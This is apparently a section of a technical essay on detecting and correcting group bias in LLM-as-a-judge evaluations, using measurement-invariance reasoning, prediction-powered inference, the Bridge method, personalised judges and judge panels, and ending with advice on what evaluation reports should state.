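A judge can fail a test because it makes mistakes or because the groups mean different things by the quality it scores. Evaluators have to decide which is the case before they repair anything. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, advise inspecting a flagged item's content and purpose before calling it unfair. The usual rule, given by Cichrová and colleagues, is then to keep the item if the second quality it measures belongs to the construct and remove it otherwise.

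In alignment, people often disagree about exactly that, so evaluators have to choose a standard before they can call a criterion biased.

### One standard or several

The case for one shared standard is strongest where experts know something that other raters don't. Whether a reply about chest pain leaves out a warning sign is a medical question, and a population's approval doesn't change the answer. A shared standard also suits minimum safety requirements, since a platform that bans instructions for poisoning someone wouldn't want a judge to pass them because one population's raters saw no harm. On the practical side, Omar and colleagues point out that most uses of human labels require a single target for each output, so the signal that raters share is what matters.

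The case for using each group's own standard rests partly on legitimacy. Ali and colleagues cite Lazar and Nelson, who argue that a demographic monoculture shapes AI safety and lacks legitimacy, and Gabriel, for whom the central problem is finding a fair way to decide whose values count. Ali and colleagues also criticise Constitutional AI, which trains models on principles that developers write in advance, because it risks enforcing a narrow set of values.

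Letting a representative panel choose the shared standard would meet much of the objection to it. But the panel's majority can still outvote a minority on what counts as a considerate reply, a question on which it has no special knowledge.

The other argument is that disagreement contains information. When Ali and colleagues tuned models on every individual toxicity rating, toxicity fell by 0.242 on the judge's scale, compared with 0.158 when they tuned on majority votes. They conclude that disagreement may be an essential safety signal. However, tuning on the average rating for each response reduced toxicity by 0.229, even though averaging also merges the raters' judgments. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come from keeping gradations that a vote discards. GPT-4o-mini also scored all the results by a single standard, so the experiment can't show that tuning on individual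 ratings better served any group's own standard.

Kraus and Kroll, whom Ali and colleagues also cite, propose preserving disagreement in tasks that involve personal values. That seems the right division. A rubric can apply one standard to factual accuracy and safety, and report tone or empathy separately for each population. The same test result then calls for different action depending on the kind of criterion:

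| Test result | With one shared standard | With each group's own standard |
|---|---|---|
| The judge underrates B's model by both populations' ratings | Correct the scores or rewrite the criterion | The same |
| The judge underrates B's model by B's ratings only | Nothing, if the named standard is A's | Give B a separate score |
| The judge's scores fall between the two populations' ratings | Nothing, if the named standard is a compromise | Give each population a separate score |
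| The judge matches B's raters, who approve advice that experts call dangerous | Correct the judge towards the experts | Nothing, unless a safety minimum overrides B's ratings |

### Removing or freeing a criterion

The easiest repair is to drop the criterion that failed, but this may be unnecessary. If a judge scores B's model 0.2 points too low on one of four criteria, B's average over all four falls by only 0.05.

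Dropping criteria also makes the total less reliable. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, quality accounts for 80% of the variance in a four-criterion total but 67% in a two-criterion total. If tone was dropped, the remaining score also measures a narrower idea of emotional awareness.

The alternative is partial invariance, which keeps the criterion in the model. Evaluators then have to report the model's estimate of average quality, because a plain average of the four scores would still contain the bias.

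Both repairs can make matters worse if evaluators choose the wrong anchor. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose true differences between two groups are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If researchers use the fifth item as the anchor, the estimated differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the second group's estimated average rises by 0.8. The model fits equally well with either set of values. An evaluator who then removed every flagged item would keep only the fifth, which is the most biased.

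### Correcting the judge with human ratings

If people rate a random sample of each model's outputs, evaluators can estimate the judge's average error for that model and subtract it. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives as

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human rating)

The judge's average comes from all the outputs, and the second average comes from the sample that people rated. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but a small sample makes it imprecise.

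To compare two models, evaluators need the difference between the judge's two average errors. Suppose human-minus-judge differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and people rate n outputs from each model. The standard error is

0.8 × √(2 / n)

For a standard error of 0.05, n has to be 2 × 0.8² / 0.05² = 512 independently rated outputs per model, or 1,024 in total. The 95% interval is then about ±0.1 points. Halving the interval would take four times as many ratings, and correcting the judge to a second population's standard would require a second set of ratings.

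If 20 people rate one model's outputs and a different 20 rate the other's, differences in strictness as large as those in the earlier example add a standard error of 0.16 alone. Having the same people rate both models' outputs removes most of this error.

The judge saves some human effort, though perhaps less than evaluators expect. If human ratings of different outputs have a standard deviation of 1.0, people could rate 800 outputs from each model and compare the models just as precisely without the judge. If the judge is so noisy that human-minus-judge differences vary more than the human ratings do, using it makes the estimate worse. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by estimating from the data how much weight to give the judge's scores.

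*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a correction for yes/no judges, and its method uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity:

true share = (share marked yes + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Evaluators need to estimate the two rates separately for each model. In the earlier invented example, a judge marked 52.3% of the White-tuned model's responses as aware and 47.7% of the Black-tuned model's, although the true share was 50% for both. With each model's own error rates, the formula returns 50% for both. With the pooled rates of 85%, it returns 53.3% and 46.7%, which widens the false gap from 4.6 points to 6.6.

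Estimating separate error rates for each model requires many human labels. If the judge is right 85% of the time, you need about 1,100 human-rated responses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.6-point difference in average error. The experts in Ali and colleagues' study rated 50 responses in total.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package called evalstats, found that ordinary significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce false positives, while prediction-powered inference stayed calibrated even with several judge biases at once. The package requires at least 15 human labels because earlier research found that the method can do worse than ignoring the judge when there are very few labels. Fifteen is far too few to compare groups, because the standard error in the example above would be 0.29 points with 15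 ratings per model.

### Modelling the gap with Bridge

Subtracting an average error corrects a model's average but not its individual scores, and it doesn't explain where the error comes from. Bridge, a method by Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, addresses both. It assumes that people place each output somewhere on a continuous scale of quality, and that cut-offs on the scale turn these positions into whole-number ratings. The judge has its own positions and cut-offs, related to people's by

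judge's position = β × people's position + γ × features

The features are properties that might affect the judge and people differently, such as length or bold text. β is how strongly the judge responds to what people value, and γ is how far a feature moves the judge away from people's judgments.

Nobody observes either set of positions, so the method recovers them in stages. Evaluators first obtain the probability that the judge gives each possible score, either directly from the model or by asking it the same question many times. They then find the positions and cut-offs that best reproduce those probabilities. Finally, they fit an ordinal regression that predicts the human ratings from the judge's positions and the features, which gives β, γ and people's cut-offs. The corrected position is

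(judge's position − γ × features) / β

Polo and colleagues tested six judges on 2,780 responses with human scores and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They used 20 to 320 human labels and left out the features. On average, the corrected judges predicted new human ratings more accurately than the raw judges and were better calibrated (their stated probabilities were closer to actual frequencies). A simpler logistic regression also helped, but Bridge was clearly better on the scored responses.

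With response features included, all six judges rated longer responses lower than people did. For GPT-4.1, one standard deviation of extra length lowered the odds of a higher score by about a third, relative to what people's ratings implied. This needn't contradict the finding that some judges prefer padded answers, because longer responses in ordinary data often contain more content, and people may give more credit for that than judges do. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging responses and overvalued bold text.

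Polo and colleagues did not compare rater groups or group-tuned models, but their equation extends to both. An evaluator can add a feature that equals 1 for outputs from B's model and 0 for those from A's. The feature's coefficient, γ, captures a difference in intercepts, and letting β differ between the models allows for unequal loadings. Suppose β is 0.8 for both models and γ is −0.4. If the judge places a reply from each model at 1.2, the corrected positions are 1.5 for A's reply and 2.0 for B's. For any score, the odds that people rate a reply at least that high would be about 1.6 times as high for B's reply as for A's.

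Fitting the model separately to A's and B's ratings gives a correction for each standard, and Polo and colleagues say that Bridge can use whatever reference the evaluator chooses. However, the gains from 20 labels are in overall accuracy, and estimating γ precisely for a group still takes hundreds of labels.

The main weakness is that the regression model may be wrong. If B's model writes short responses and the regression includes length, part of the bias against B's model shows up in the length coefficient instead of the group coefficient. Leaving length out gives the total bias, and including it helps explain the cause. Even then, the coefficients are only associations, because nobody varied response length experimentally.

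*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which limits the judge's error within many overlapping groups at once. For each group of comparisons, it checks whether the judge's confidence in an answer matches how often people prefer that answer. It does this separately for each band of confidence and takes the largest mismatch as the bias, so opposite errors at high and low confidence can't cancel. The method protects only the groups that evaluators define, and evaluators must still decide whose preferences to compare the judge against.

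### Showing the judge one person's past choices

Adding a demographic label to the prompt makes judges agree more with some groups and less with others, so researchers have tried showing judges a person's past choices instead. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators made 4,200 choices between chatbot replies, picking the more helpful or less harmful one or calling them equal. The judge saw one to eight of a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. In some versions, it also saw the person's spoken explanation of each choice or a log of their clicks and reading times.

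| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judge with examples, average of all 64 settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended setting | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| The same model without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |

The recommended setting used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations. Its 9.9-point gain on harmlessness is probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers picked this setting from many using the same test choices they used to measure the gain. Explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as the logs, which often reduced accuracy.

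The judges did better with examples from the person whose answers they were predicting than with examples from someone else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. So they did learn something about individuals. But averaged over the settings, they didn't clearly beat a rule that always predicts a person's most common answer.

The method also worked worst for the people who most need a group-specific judge. The more often someone disagreed with the other annotators, the less accurately the judges predicted their choices. When someone disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted their choice correctly 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. He and colleagues note that predicting the consensus would always be wrong in these cases, but random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time.

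The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may use examples better. The study also concerns individuals, so it did not test whether a judge can learn a whole population's standard from a few members' choices. Polo and colleagues found that examples in the prompt did poorly compared with statistical correction.

### Panels and separate judges

Adding judges to include more perspectives doesn't help much, because their errors are too similar. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined nine judges from seven model families on tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

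*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures how well a panel of judges reproduces the spread of human answers, which is closer to what a pluralistic evaluation needs. On three similar tasks, labels from 32 judges came about as close to the human distribution as labels from 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Even an unlimited number of judges of the same kind would match only an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 people.

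Choosing a panel's judges for their differences works better than choosing the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped at most two members. They replaced judges in the top six for individual accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. Their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

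Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent.

These studies compared panels with pooled human answers, so they don't show whether a panel is fair to a particular group. Weighting the members can't remove a bias they all share. It helps only if some members are less biased or biased the other way, and evaluators need B's ratings to identify those members.

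Evaluators could use those ratings to choose a different judge for each population. They would have to choose separately for each task, because Omar and colleagues found that judges qualified to replace a human rater in only 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. No judge qualified on four of their 20 datasets. Scores from different judges also aren't on the same scale without further correction.

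### One score per group, or no comparison

When populations really have different standards, reporting a separate score for each is often the most honest option. In the earlier crossed design, raters in population A put A's model ahead by 0.2 points, and raters in population B put B's model ahead by 0.3. A single ranking depends on how the populations are weighted, and A's model comes first only if A gets more than 60% of the weight. Readers can see this only if evaluators publish both gaps.

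This approach requires a separate set of ratings for each population. Wu and Bodhwani warn that finer groups have fewer people for each estimate, so small subgroups may need wide intervals or no score at all. A group's average can also hide disagreement among its members, which is a reason to report the spread.

If evaluators can't correct the scores or find suitable raters, they can withhold the comparison. Researchers dispute how often this is necessary. Meuleman and colleagues defend invariance testing as a condition for comparing groups, while Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, argues that simple descriptive comparisons can still be valid after a failed test. Using European Social Survey data on trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries, Bratt found that countries' plain average scores were practically indistinguishable from estimates that allowed for unequal measurement.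 Bratt still cautions that confidence intervals around plain averages can be too narrow.

That is good evidence that small violations scattered over several questions may not change a comparison much. It is less reassuring about an LLM judge, because both kinds of score came from the same answers and would share any bias that affects every question.

Withholding a comparison between two models is the right choice when nobody has human ratings of both models' outputs and the gap between their scores is small enough for a plausible bias to explain it. Evaluators can still publish results that the judge's scores support, such as a ranking of replies from the same model.

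### What a report of judge scores should state

Readers can't interpret a judge's score without knowing whose ratings it stands for. A report should state which population supplied the reference ratings, how the evaluators recruited the raters, how many people took part and how many outputs they rated. It should give the judge's agreement with the raters for each rater group and each model, with uncertainty intervals, and count overly high and overly low scores separately.

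It should also state which level of invariance held, because that determines what anyone may compare:

| Level that held | Comparisons it permits |
|---|---|
| None | Outputs within one group |
| Configural | Which criteria go together in each group |
| Metric | Effects, such as how much extra tuning improves each model |
| Scalar | Average quality as the factor model estimates it |
| Scalar, with equal average quality and equal omega | Single outputs from different groups |

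*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance supports comparing plain averages when scores are continuous, but only partly when they are ordered categories, so averages of whole-number scores need extra care. The last row follows Sočan. All the comparisons between groups also assume that the judge doesn't mark one group down on every criterion, and you can check this only with outside ratings.

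Yang and colleagues add technical details, including how many verdicts the software could read, the rule for those it couldn't, the effect of reversing the order of answers, and the correlation between panel members' errors. The rule for unreadable verdicts can create a gap. In their debate experiment, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for answer A, and they had no record of how often this happened. Such a default affects a model more if its style makes the judge's verdicts harder to read.

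A short statement can cover the essentials, as in this invented example: "The judge scored 2,000 replies from each model on four criteria. The same 100 Black and 100 White American adults rated 512 replies from each model. The judge's scores for the Black-tuned model were 0.1 points below White raters' and 0.4 points below Black raters'. Loadings were equal across models, but intercepts were not. We can therefore use the scores to compare how much tuning improved each model, but not to compare the models' average emotional awareness."
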